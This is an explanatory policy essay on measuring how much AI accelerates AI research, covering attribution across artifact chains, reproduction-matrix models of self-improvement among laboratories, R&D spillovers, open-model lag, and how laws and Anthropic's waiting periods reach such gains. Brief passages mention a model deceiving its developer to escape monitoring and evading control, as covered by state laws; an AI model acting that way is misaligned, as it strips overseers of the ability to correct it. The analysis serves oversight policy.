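Real chains are often long. Adhikesaven and colleagues verified 1,654 links upstream of four model releases, and only 484 of them began at a release. A one-hop rule would ignore the other 71 percent of links, but probably a much smaller share of the gain, since influence usually shrinks with distance. Even a two-hop limit can leave a lot of work. Gitcoin's Ethereum graph stops two hops from the core projects and still has more than 40,000 links to weight.

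Early rules for reporting emissions had the same weakness. Under many of them, companies were asked to report only their own emissions and those from the energy they bought. Matthews and colleagues calculated that these made up 26 percent of total supply-chain emissions for the average American industry. The figure was 93 percent for power generation but 6 percent for book publishing, so a narrow boundary distorted comparisons between industries as well as lowering the totals. The researchers also warned that companies may see the rules as a moving target if regulators start with a narrow boundary and widen it later.

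A cut-off based on weight would work better than one based on hops, because the number of hops depends partly on packaging. A publisher can release a classifier separately or as part of the dataset it filtered. An auditor could follow each route until its combined weight became negligible, and treat the rest as uncertain. In the three-artifact case, stopping after one hop leaves 6 percent of the model's gain unexamined. AI might have produced anywhere from none to all of that 6 percent, so the total AI share is between 26 and 32 percent. The auditor can stop there if the limit is 35 percent, but has to examine the library if it is 30.

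Some routes form loops. Suppose the library's developers also use the dataset to test their code, and 10 percent of the library's gain comes from the dataset. Each artifact's total now depends on the other's. The equation still has a solution, because each pass around the loop adds only 2 percent (0.20 × 0.10) as much as the previous one. The dataset's AI share rises from 51 to 52.0 percent, the library's from 5 to 10.2, and the model's from 26.3 to 27.7.

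The method fails only if a group of artifacts' entire gain comes from one another and none comes from anyone's direct work, which can't happen in practice. Auditors can also avoid loops by treating each version as a separate artifact, since version 2 of a library can use only datasets that already exist, but this requires many more rows. Neither approach captures feedback over time, in which an improvement speeds up later research.

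### What would have happened without AI

The input-output equation divides up a gain that has already happened, but it doesn't estimate G₀, the gain the developer would have made without AI, which is part of the formula for AI's share. Emissions accounting has the same gap. The GHG Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* separates *allocated* emissions, which a rule assigns to a company, from *avoided* emissions, which would have entered the atmosphere if the company had acted differently. A builder who switches to a cleaner concrete supplier lowers its allocated emissions, but if the cleaner supplier's former customers now buy from the dirtier plant, the switch has avoided almost no emissions.

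The same thing can happen with data. Suppose Birch had to replace the AI-generated dataset that multiplied its efficiency by 1.15 with a similar one, written by another company's model, that multiplies it by 1.14. Birch would lose only 1.3 percent of its total gain (on the logarithmic scale). If every developer lost every AI-made dataset, and the best human-written substitute multiplied efficiency by 1.04, Birch would lose 15.5 percent. The table of Birch's gains credited the same dataset with 21.6 percent.

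CraneMath, which Ai2 built for Olmo 3, is one such substitute. It is a Qwen-based remake of the SwallowMath dataset. A developer who lost either dataset could use the other, though they may not be equally good.

An auditor who removes one developer's datasets one at a time can therefore badly misjudge AI's contribution. If five AI-made datasets are interchangeable, removing any one barely reduces the gain, and the five small losses add up to almost nothing. Removing all five together could reduce the gain a great deal. Single removals are the easiest experiments to run, but they understate AI's contribution most where AI-made artifacts are most plentiful.

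Nobody can remove AI-made data from the whole field to measure its effect, but a developer could approximate this by training two small models, one on its normal data and one with every known AI-made dataset replaced by the best human-written alternative. Undisclosed AI work would remain in both models, which would make the estimate too low. But today's human-written alternatives may be worse than those people would have made without AI, which would make the estimate too high. The experiment would also leave out the effects on other laboratories' methods and tools.

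Removing the dataset from Birch alone shows what Birch would lose without it. If the concern is how fast AI is advancing, the relevant comparison is removing the dataset from everyone.

### Contributions that people would have made later

AI often only makes something happen sooner. Suppose the dataset came out in January and people would have finished an equally good one in July. The whole gain from the dataset is due to AI for a model trained in April, but none of it is for a model trained in October, because the human version would have been available by then. The input-output equation gives AI the same credit for both models.

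AI's share of a gain can be calculated from the field's lead, meaning how many months ahead it is of where it would be without AI. AI raises the pace of progress only while this lead is growing. If AI brings every contribution forward by six months, the field stays six months ahead, but once it has that lead it moves no faster than it would have without AI. If progress without AI would have been steady and the lead grows by L months over a period of T months, the field makes as much progress in that period as it would have made in T + L months without AI. AI's share of the gain is then L / (T + L). A lead that grows by six months in a year gives a share of one third, and one that grows by twelve months gives one half, which corresponds to a doubling of the pace.

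Estimating how much later each gain would have come without AI fits the purpose of a speed limit better than asking who made each artifact. But these estimates are guesses, such as ngxson's estimate that DeepSeek-R1 saved another weekend of work. The delays also can't always be added together. If ten independent contributions each arrive six months early, the field is about six months ahead. If each one had to wait for the one before it, the field could be as much as five years ahead.

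### When many developers inherit the same artifact

Suppose ten laboratories use the AI-generated dataset and each gains 0.140 from it on the logarithmic scale. Their gains add up to 1.40. This is a reasonable measure of the total benefit, since all ten models improved, but not of how much research AI did, because a model wrote the dataset only once.

Companies face a similar problem when they count greenhouse gas emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used reporting standard, divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers its direct emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, including those of its suppliers and customers. Methane from a dairy farm is Scope 1 for the farm and Scope 3 for both the chocolate company that buys the milk and the shop that sells the chocolate. Internal gain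 resembles Scope 1, and inherited gain resembles the part of Scope 3 that comes from suppliers.

A total can use Scope 1 alone, because adding it up across all companies counts each emission once. Scope 3 shows how much each company depends on others. Matthews and colleagues calculated that the US Postal Service could eliminate all the carbon dioxide from its own vehicles and cut its full footprint by only about 10 percent, because it hires trucking companies and airlines for much of its transport. AI shares could work the same way. A regulator would measure how much AI is doing by adding up the direct AI work in each organization, and would use inherited shares only to describe individual developers.

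Some economists want a single set of figures that does both. Matthews and colleagues describe Lenzen's method for dividing every emission between producers and consumers so that the shares add up to the true total. They doubt that many firms would do the accounting, since each firm has many products with different supply chains.

Splitting responsibility among users raises a more basic problem for an attribution threshold. Suppose the dataset's maker keeps half the responsibility and its ten users split the rest. Each user is then responsible for 5 percent of the dataset, and the dataset's part of Birch's gain drops from 21.6 percent to about 1 percent. With a hundred users, it would be about 0.1 percent. The official AI share of Birch's model would fall as more developers used the dataset, even though the model was just as capable. Splitting makes sense for a tonne of carbon dioxide, which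 enters the atmosphere once however many companies report it. But one developer's use of a dataset doesn't reduce its benefit to the others, so each developer's share has to include the full benefit.

Scope 3 reporting also still has unsolved problems after years of practice. Most companies can't get data from their suppliers, so they multiply what they spend by an industry average. These averages can be wrong for a particular supply chain. Stanford's *What most corporate carbon reports get wrong, and how to fix them* notes that models based only on American data may miss the impact of energy-intensive goods from China and Russia. The GHG Institute points out that a company using averages can lower its reported emissions only by spending less, and that switching to a cleaner supplier of the same product has no effect. Similarly, if a regulator gave every public Python library the same average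 AI share, a developer who replaced a mostly AI-written library with a human-written one would still report the same AI share.

Changes in method can move the figures as much as changes in behaviour. In a survey that the GHG Institute cites, 70 percent of companies had recalculated their starting figures within five years, and changes in method caused half of those recalculations. An AI share could also cross a limit this way, for example if a better detector found old AI-written code.

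The GHG Institute also objects to companies that mix the two kinds of accounting. A chocolate company might use an average figure for its milk, pay for equipment that cuts methane on some farms, and subtract the avoided emissions from its allocated total. The result measures neither what the company is responsible for nor what it changed. A developer could do the same with an attribution threshold by using the input-output equation for most artifacts but leaving out any AI-made dataset that people "would have written anyway". A regulator could prevent this by requiring separate figures for the AI share of the gain as it happened and the estimated difference AI made, and by specifying which figure the limit applies to.

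## When improvements circulate between organizations

The share of a past gain that came from AI doesn't show how much that gain will speed up later research, at the same developer or elsewhere. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) gives a mathematical condition for when improvements start to multiply, and extends it to groups of organizations that learn from each other.

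### How one improvement leads to the next

Burtsev starts with a single research organization. Its capability, x, measures how far the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Capability grows at the rate

dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ

- r is the baseline pace, which depends on staff, money and chips.
- f(x) is the ease of further research. It falls as the easy discoveries run out, and σ is the rate at which it falls with each unit of progress.
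- e^Φ is the factor by which AI speeds up research. It depends on the capability the organization had some time earlier, because a better model takes a while to affect the work. Burtsev calls this delay τ.

The AI factor rises with capability, but not all of the possible increase reaches the next model. Let a be the gain in research productivity from each unit of capability if nothing got in the way, and χ the fraction of it that survives review, testing and training. The *reproduction number* compares what survives with the growing difficulty of research:

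R = χa / σ

Suppose a small step in capability could raise research productivity by 4 percent, but a quarter of that gain is lost because people can't check everything the AI produces, leaving 3 percent. If the same step makes further research 5 percent harder, R is 3/5, or 0.6. An organization that makes an unexpected discovery gets ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed, but with R at 0.6 that lead shrinks over time, because the discovery makes later research harder by more than it helps. If R is above 1, the lead grows by itself.

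R depends on how fast the AI factor is still rising, while AI's share of a gain depends on how large that factor already is. One laboratory could therefore have a high AI share and an R below 1, while another has a low share and an R above 1. An attribution threshold would stop the first laboratory and let the second continue.

The pace of progress is also a poor guide to R. Twice as many researchers and chips would double r but leave R unchanged, unless the extra chips allowed people to test more of the AI's work and so raised χ. An R above 1 can be hard to notice at first. However much a laboratory spends, its lead can't grow faster than (ln R)/τ. With a delay of six months, the lead can grow by at most 21 percent a year if R is 1.1, and can at most quadruple each year if R is 2.

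R also doesn't stay above 1 indefinitely if the current approach to AI has a limit. Research gets harder as it nears that limit, which pushes R towards zero until someone finds a better approach. But feedback can matter a great deal even if R never reaches 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R stays below 1 throughout, but AI assistance still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74.

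### Three laboratories that learn from each other

An improvement at one laboratory can raise productivity at another, so a single number isn't enough to describe several organizations. Burtsev uses a *reproduction matrix*, a table with a row and a column for each organization. Each diagonal entry is an organization's internal R. Every other entry measures how strongly an improvement at the column's organization produces further improvement at the row's organization, relative to how quickly research is getting harder there.

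Following improvements through successive rounds of research shows whether they multiply in the group. Whatever the starting point, each organization's share of the improvements eventually settles, and the total then changes by the same factor every round. That factor is the matrix's largest *eigenvalue*, and it plays the role of R for the group. It is the largest λ for which Kv = λv, where K is the matrix and v lists the settled shares.

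Take three laboratories, each with an internal value of 0.6, that pass 0.25 to each of the others. If one of them makes an improvement worth 100 units, the next rounds look like this:

| Round | Laboratory on its own | The same laboratory in the group | Each of the other two | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 25 | 110 |
| 2 | 36 | 48.5 | 36.3 | 121 |
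| 3 | 21.6 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 133.1 |

The laboratory's improvement fades if it works alone, but in the group it grows by 10 percent a round, because each laboratory gets 0.6 from itself and 0.5 from the others, for a total of 1.1. All three laboratories could truthfully report an internal value well below 1 while the group's value was above 1.

Different restrictions change the group's value by very different amounts:

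| Change | Group value |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| One laboratory's internal value falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | 1.005 |
| One laboratory's internal value falls to zero | 0.98 |
| All three internal values fall from 0.6 to 0.467 | 0.97 |
| Every transfer falls from 0.25 to 0.15 | 0.90 |

A rule that cut one laboratory's internal feedback by two thirds would leave the group's value just above 1. The restricted laboratory would still receive improvements from the other two and pass some of the benefit back. Once each laboratory's share of the circulating improvement settled, the restricted laboratory would have 62 percent as much as each of the others. The rule would have less effect in a larger group. If ten laboratories had the same internal value and each received the same total of 0.5 from the others, cutting one laboratory's internal value to 0.2 would lower the group's value only from 1.10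 to 1.08.

The comparison with transfers is a little unfair, though, because reducing six transfers by 0.10 each removes 0.6 from the matrix, while the cut at one laboratory removes 0.4. The cut in the fourth row of the table also removes 0.4, but spreads it over all three laboratories and brings the group down to 0.97. Taking 0.4 equally from the six transfers would have the same effect. Much of the weakness of the one-laboratory rule therefore comes from concentrating the cut in one place. What a single laboratory passes on can also matter more than what it does internally. If one of the three kept its internal value of 0.6 but passed nothing to the others, the group would fall to 0.85.

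The result also depends on the laboratories being equal. Suppose instead that a leading laboratory has an internal value of 1.0, two smaller ones have 0.4, and every transfer is 0.1. The group's value is then 1.04. Reducing the leader's internal value by 0.4 lowers the group's value to 0.70, so a rule on one developer would be enough in a field that one developer dominates.

All of these calculations treat the entries as fixed, which is reasonable only for small improvements over a short period. They also assume that a restriction on one laboratory doesn't change what the others do, but rivals might invest more to take advantage of it, or slow down because they felt less pressure. Finally, they assume that internal and inherited improvements can be added together. If two laboratories discover the same method independently, passing it on adds nothing, so transfers between laboratories that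 do very similar work may be weaker than they look. Burtsev proves the condition for groups only for the case without delays. For a single organization, a delay changes how quickly a lead grows but not whether it grows.

### Closed, open and global research

Burtsev simulates three ways of organizing AI research. The capability scale runs from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current approach), with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without AI feedback, AGI would arrive after 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to roughly match expert surveys. The times in the table are for whichever organization gets there first.

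| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values | 1.0 for the leader, below 1 for two others | all below 1 | all below 1 |
| Transfers | weak | strong | uneven, strongest between the leading blocs |
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Feedback delay | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Years to AGI | 10.4 | 9.75 | 9.0 |
| Years to superintelligence | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
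| Years between the two | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The open ecosystem has the least research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories, yet it reaches both thresholds sooner. Global competition reaches AGI first but takes longer than the open ecosystem to go from AGI to superintelligence, despite having 50% more research effort. A regulator who looked only at total investment, or only at each organization's internal value, would rank these cases wrongly.

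Burtsev states that all the strategic parameters are illustrative, so none of these times is a forecast. No one has directly measured the strength of AI feedback, the fraction that survives development or the rate at which research gets harder. The positions of AGI and superintelligence on the scale are also arbitrary. The three cases differ in effort, delay and internal values as well as in transfers, so they can't show how many years openness alone would save. They do show that strong enough transfers can outweigh lower effort and slower development, but whether real transfers are that strong would have to be measured.

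### Nine percent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues try to roughly measure the feedback. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. For that to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1.

The first quantity is the return to research. The efficiency of training methods has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and experimental computing power behind it, which gives a return of about 1. The second is the gain in capability from more efficient training methods. An e-fold (2.7-fold) rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. The third is the extra research effort that each ECI point brings. For the product of the three to exceed 1, each point must increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15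 percent. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

To estimate how close the field is to sustaining an acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude speeds up their work about fourfold. Studies had found no clear speed-up in early 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above that model, so a fourfold increase means the speed-up grew by about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, so by this estimate the feedback would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain an acceleration.

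Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work. It also concerns tasks done by people, while much research depends on computing power for experiments. For both reasons, the true rate is probably below 9 percent per point. But that rate is an average over 16 points, and the recent rate could be higher. If the speed-up went from twofold to fourfold over just the last five points, the latest rate would be 15 percent per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

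*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for explosive growth based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Its model covers feedback between research sectors and feedback through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors make growth explosive, reaching infinity in the model within six years. The matrix's rows and columns stand for training methods, data and several kinds of computing power, not for separate organizations. The model can therefore represent a chip designer that benefits from better software, but not a laboratory that benefits from a rival's dataset.

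That makes it unclear whether 0.56 describes one laboratory or the whole group, which could determine whether the field is above or below 1. If three laboratories each had an internal value of 0.56 and each passed 0.25 to each of the others, the group's value would be 1.06. But the group reading fits the data better, because the return of 1 comes from progress across the field, and each laboratory's progress includes what it learned from others. If half of a typical laboratory's progress came from outside, its return on its own research would be only about 0.5. It would then need about 31 percent more research effort per ECI point to sustain an acceleration alone, and its internal value would be about 0.28. On this reading, the 0.56 already includes transfers, if other laboratories get as much help from AI as Anthropic's staff report.

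### Spillovers between firms

Settling this would take estimates of the transfers themselves. Tracing artifacts between laboratories is slow, and documentation is getting worse. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that the share going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Downloads give some idea of who relies on whom. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent. But download counts can misrepresent this reliance, because a laboratory can download a model once and use it to write a billion training examples, while thousands of hobbyists download another model just to chat with it.

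Economists have a way to estimate what firms learn from each other's research without tracing any particular idea. A *spillover* is the effect of one organization's research on the productivity of another's. In Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, the starting point is that firms learn most from others that work on similar technology. Two firms are close if they patent in the same fields. For each firm, Jaffe adds up the research spending of all the other firms, giving more weight to the close ones:

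Sᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼRⱼ

Here Rⱼ is firm j's research spending and wᵢⱼ is its closeness to firm i. A regression estimates how a firm's results vary with Sᵢ, holding the firm's own spending constant.

Jaffe found that firms with research-intensive neighbours produced more patents for each dollar of their own research, and that the firms that did the most research benefited most. If AI laboratories are similar, the leading developers gain more from the research commons than small ones do, even though they need it less. The effect on profits was mixed, and firms whose research was well below average lost overall, presumably because stronger competitors took some of their business. A study of AI spillovers should measure capability or training efficiency rather than profits, because a laboratory could learn a lot from a rival and still lose revenue to it.

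The main difficulty is that neighbours share conditions as well as knowledge. Suppose a new generation of chips makes every laboratory's research 30 percent more productive, and they all respond by doing more of it. A simple regression would show each laboratory doing better when its neighbours do more research, even if none learned anything from the others. Jaffe calls such shared conditions technological opportunity and tries to estimate them separately. Jaffe's earlier paper, *Market Demand, Technological Opportunity and Research Spillovers on R&D Intensity* (1984), found that spillovers remained after controlling for each firm's industry and technological position. But such controls remove only the shared conditions they capture.

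Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, have a better solution. Changes in US federal and state tax incentives make research cheaper for some firms than for others. When a firm does more research because of a tax change, a new scientific opportunity can't be the reason. If its technological neighbours then become more productive, they probably learned something from it. Using data on American firms, Bloom and colleagues found that the benefits of learning outweighed the losses from competition, and that society's total return from research was at least twice that of the firm that paid for it.

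*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) added data up to 2015. It found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, although the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4. This stability is mildly encouraging for applying the results elsewhere, but AI research differs from the average industry in how much of its work is public and how fast it moves.

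A ratio of 2 means that others gain as much from a firm's research as the firm does. As a rough illustration, if that held for the three laboratories with internal values of 0.6, each would pass on 0.6 in total, or 0.3 to each of the others, and the group's value would be 1.2. That is probably too high, because the economists' ratio compares returns in money, not research productivity, and many of the firms that benefit from AI research don't develop AI. But the ratio suggests that transfers as large as the internal values wouldn't be unusual.

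Repeating these regressions for AI developers would be hard. Bloom and colleagues could compare many firms with different sets of neighbours, but only a few laboratories train leading models. These laboratories all work on nearly the same technology, so Sᵢ rises and falls almost identically for each. To avoid mistaking shared trends for spillovers, a regression would have to remove everything common to all laboratories in a given year, which would also remove most of the spillovers.

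Researchers need an event that changes how much research one laboratory does, or how much it shares, for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. Export controls on chips, a long outage at a data centre or a sudden change of licence might work. Researchers could then compare laboratories that relied heavily on the affected one with those that didn't. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 came from a risk in one of its own models, but two weeks of partial interruption would be too short to show up in other companies' results. Even a successful study would estimate transfers from all research, by humans and AI, so researchers would still have to estimate how much of the extra research came from better AI to fill in the reproduction matrix.

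### How far open models are behind

The delay before other developers match the leaders is another source of evidence. Much of the research on this delay concerns *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of the best open-weight model and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

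Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from January to late May 2026 and found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. It counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model wasn't significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 16 points correspond to a fourfold difference in research productivity, so 8 points would correspond to a twofold difference. A laboratory that used only open-weight models would therefore get much less help from AI than one using the best closed models, although most laboratories can also pay for access to closed ones.

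How far open models lag behind the leading ones depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in judging the assembly of furniture from photographs. On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of only four to five months, down from six to ten in 2025. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may tune them to the public tests, which would make them look closer to the leaders than they are. Leading companies also keep some of their best models private, so the true lag is probably longer than in comparisons of released models.

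It is tempting to read a short lag as proof that improvements spread quickly. But two runners at the same speed stay the same distance apart even if neither helps the other. Suppose the leader improves at a pace s, the follower would improve at a pace u without any help, and learning from the leader closes the gap at a rate c per year. The gap stops changing when the follower's learning makes up for its slower pace, which gives a lag of

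(1 − u/s) / c

If a follower is four months (a third of a year) behind the leader and could manage only half the leader's pace alone, its c must be 1.5. If it could manage 90 percent of that pace alone, its c must be 0.3. The same lag is therefore consistent with transfers that differ by a factor of five. The lag also doesn't measure transfer in the opposite direction, such as when a closed model benefits from an open dataset or from an optimizer that outsiders developed.

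The follower's recovery after the leader suddenly pulls ahead would be more informative. Half of the extra gap should disappear in about five and a half months if c is 1.5, but should take more than two years to disappear if c is 0.3. Researchers would have to average over many releases, because the lag also grows each day that passes without a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had come out. Researchers would also have to check that the follower hadn't received a large shipment of chips in the meantime, which would shorten the gap without any transfer.

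## What rules on a single developer reach

Improvements spread from one laboratory to another, but laws on AI development mostly place duties on one company at a time. Three cases show how much of AI's contribution such a law can reach:

- A laboratory has a new model that it hasn't released, and the model writes the code that trains its successor.
- The laboratory installs the latest version of a public library, which volunteers and other companies made faster with their own AI tools.
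- A university publishes a training method that an AI agent found, and every laboratory adopts it.

The unreleased model's code brings internal gain. The library and the university's method bring inherited gain.

### Who has duties

| Rule | Who has duties | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
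| New York, RAISE Act | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
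| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Developers of advanced models | Proposals in the US Congress; none is law |

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

The American thresholds are high by design. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet objections. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits, excluded models below the computing threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a developer. Illinois later required independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from the other two states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety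 Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

### The cases under state law

Rules on a single developer focus most on unreleased models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer has 15 days to report it.

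The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes almost the same duties, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In Illinois, an auditor will also examine large developers every year.

None of this requires the laboratory to measure how much its model speeds up research. Both the California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A laboratory could truthfully report a low risk of such an incident while its model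 doubled the pace of research. The duties on internal use wouldn't apply to a smaller model that wrote the training code if that model was trained separately with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The library's maintainers have no duties under the law, because they don't train frontier models. The laboratory's only duty that bears on the library is to describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A hidden flaw that leaked the weights would therefore matter under the law, but the laboratory wouldn't have to mention a change that cut training time by 12 percent.

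The university would usually have no duties either, because few universities could afford a training run of that size. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models. The laboratories that adopt the method have to publish a report when they deploy a new model, and large laboratories must include summaries of their risk assessments. Those assessments cover the finished model, including whatever the method and the library added to its abilities, but they don't have to identify where the improvement came from.

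### The EU's duties and its questions about synthetic data

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its duties generally begin when a company puts a general-purpose model on the market, so a model that stays inside the laboratory is mostly exempt. The Act's explanatory text excludes a developer's own model if its use is purely internal, isn't essential for providing a product or service to others, and doesn't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers the unreleased model, since a lawyer could argue that writing a commercial model's training code is essential for providing that commercial model.

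The library's maintainers and the university have no duties as long as they release only code and a paper. The laboratory must document its training methods, its main design choices and the origin of its data, and give regulators the documents on request. The laboratory would have to describe the university's method, but would not have to disclose whether a person or an AI agent found it.

The Act comes closest to covering inherited gain through the public summary of training data. The European Commission's template for that summary, published in July 2025, requires a provider to state whether it generated synthetic data to train the model or had someone else do so on its behalf. If so, the provider must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and give information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. Answers to this question should reveal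 work such as Nvidia's use of Qwen to rewrite web pages.

A provider that downloads a dataset written by another company's model lists it under a separate heading for public datasets, and has to name it only if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type. That part of the form has no question about whether AI wrote the data. The synthetic-data question covers only models that generated data, so it would not cover the Llama ratings used to build FineMath. The provider also doesn't have to estimate how much any dataset improved the model, although an attribution threshold would require that estimate.

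### Proposals in Congress

Each of the three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. But maintainers and universities would have duties only if they developed such models themselves.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That may come too late to cover what the model does before release. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, point out that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, and a model could write a great deal of training code in that time.

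The SAFE AI Act would do more in all three cases. It would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could see the unreleased model at work, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Because that limit applies to total growth, it would automatically cover gains from the library and the university's method. But the proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

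### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a simpler restriction on using AI to improve AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model much more capable than earlier ones could be used to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also thinks federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

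As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

The waiting period directly stops the unreleased model from writing its successor's training code, but the previous model can keep writing that code throughout. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. Many tools, such as a program that schedules experiments, serve both safety and capabilities research.

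Anthropic's wait doesn't affect the library or the university, and doesn't stop Anthropic from using what they produce. Amodei's wording for a law doesn't specify whose use it would forbid, so legislators could extend it to outsiders, though enforcing it against anonymous contributors would be very hard. If the law bound only the developer, the company could get around the wait. It could release its new model to customers on day 30 of a 90-day wait, outsiders could use the model to improve a public library, and the company could install the improved library. Banning release until the wait had ended would prevent this, but would also keep the model from everyone else. A 14-day wait leaves much less opportunity for this workaround, because companies usually take longer than that to release a model.

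The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much these waits would slow progress (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
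|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, and calls this assumption generous. The 14-day figures are based on the assumption that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. Because both analyses use the same model of AI progress, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

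A wait delays research by less than its full length, because research continues with a model that is only slightly worse. Suppose the new model would make research 20 percent faster than the old one. Researchers would then get as much done in 60 days with the old model as in 50 with the new one, so a 60-day wait delays them by ten days. This happens again with each new model, so waits of 60 days can add up to a delay of 126 days.

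Häggström finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, in what he calls an optimistic assumption, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days.

### The six-week training delay

Anthropic has also postponed a training run, which Amodei announced on 30 November (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the announcement, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks or more, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision.

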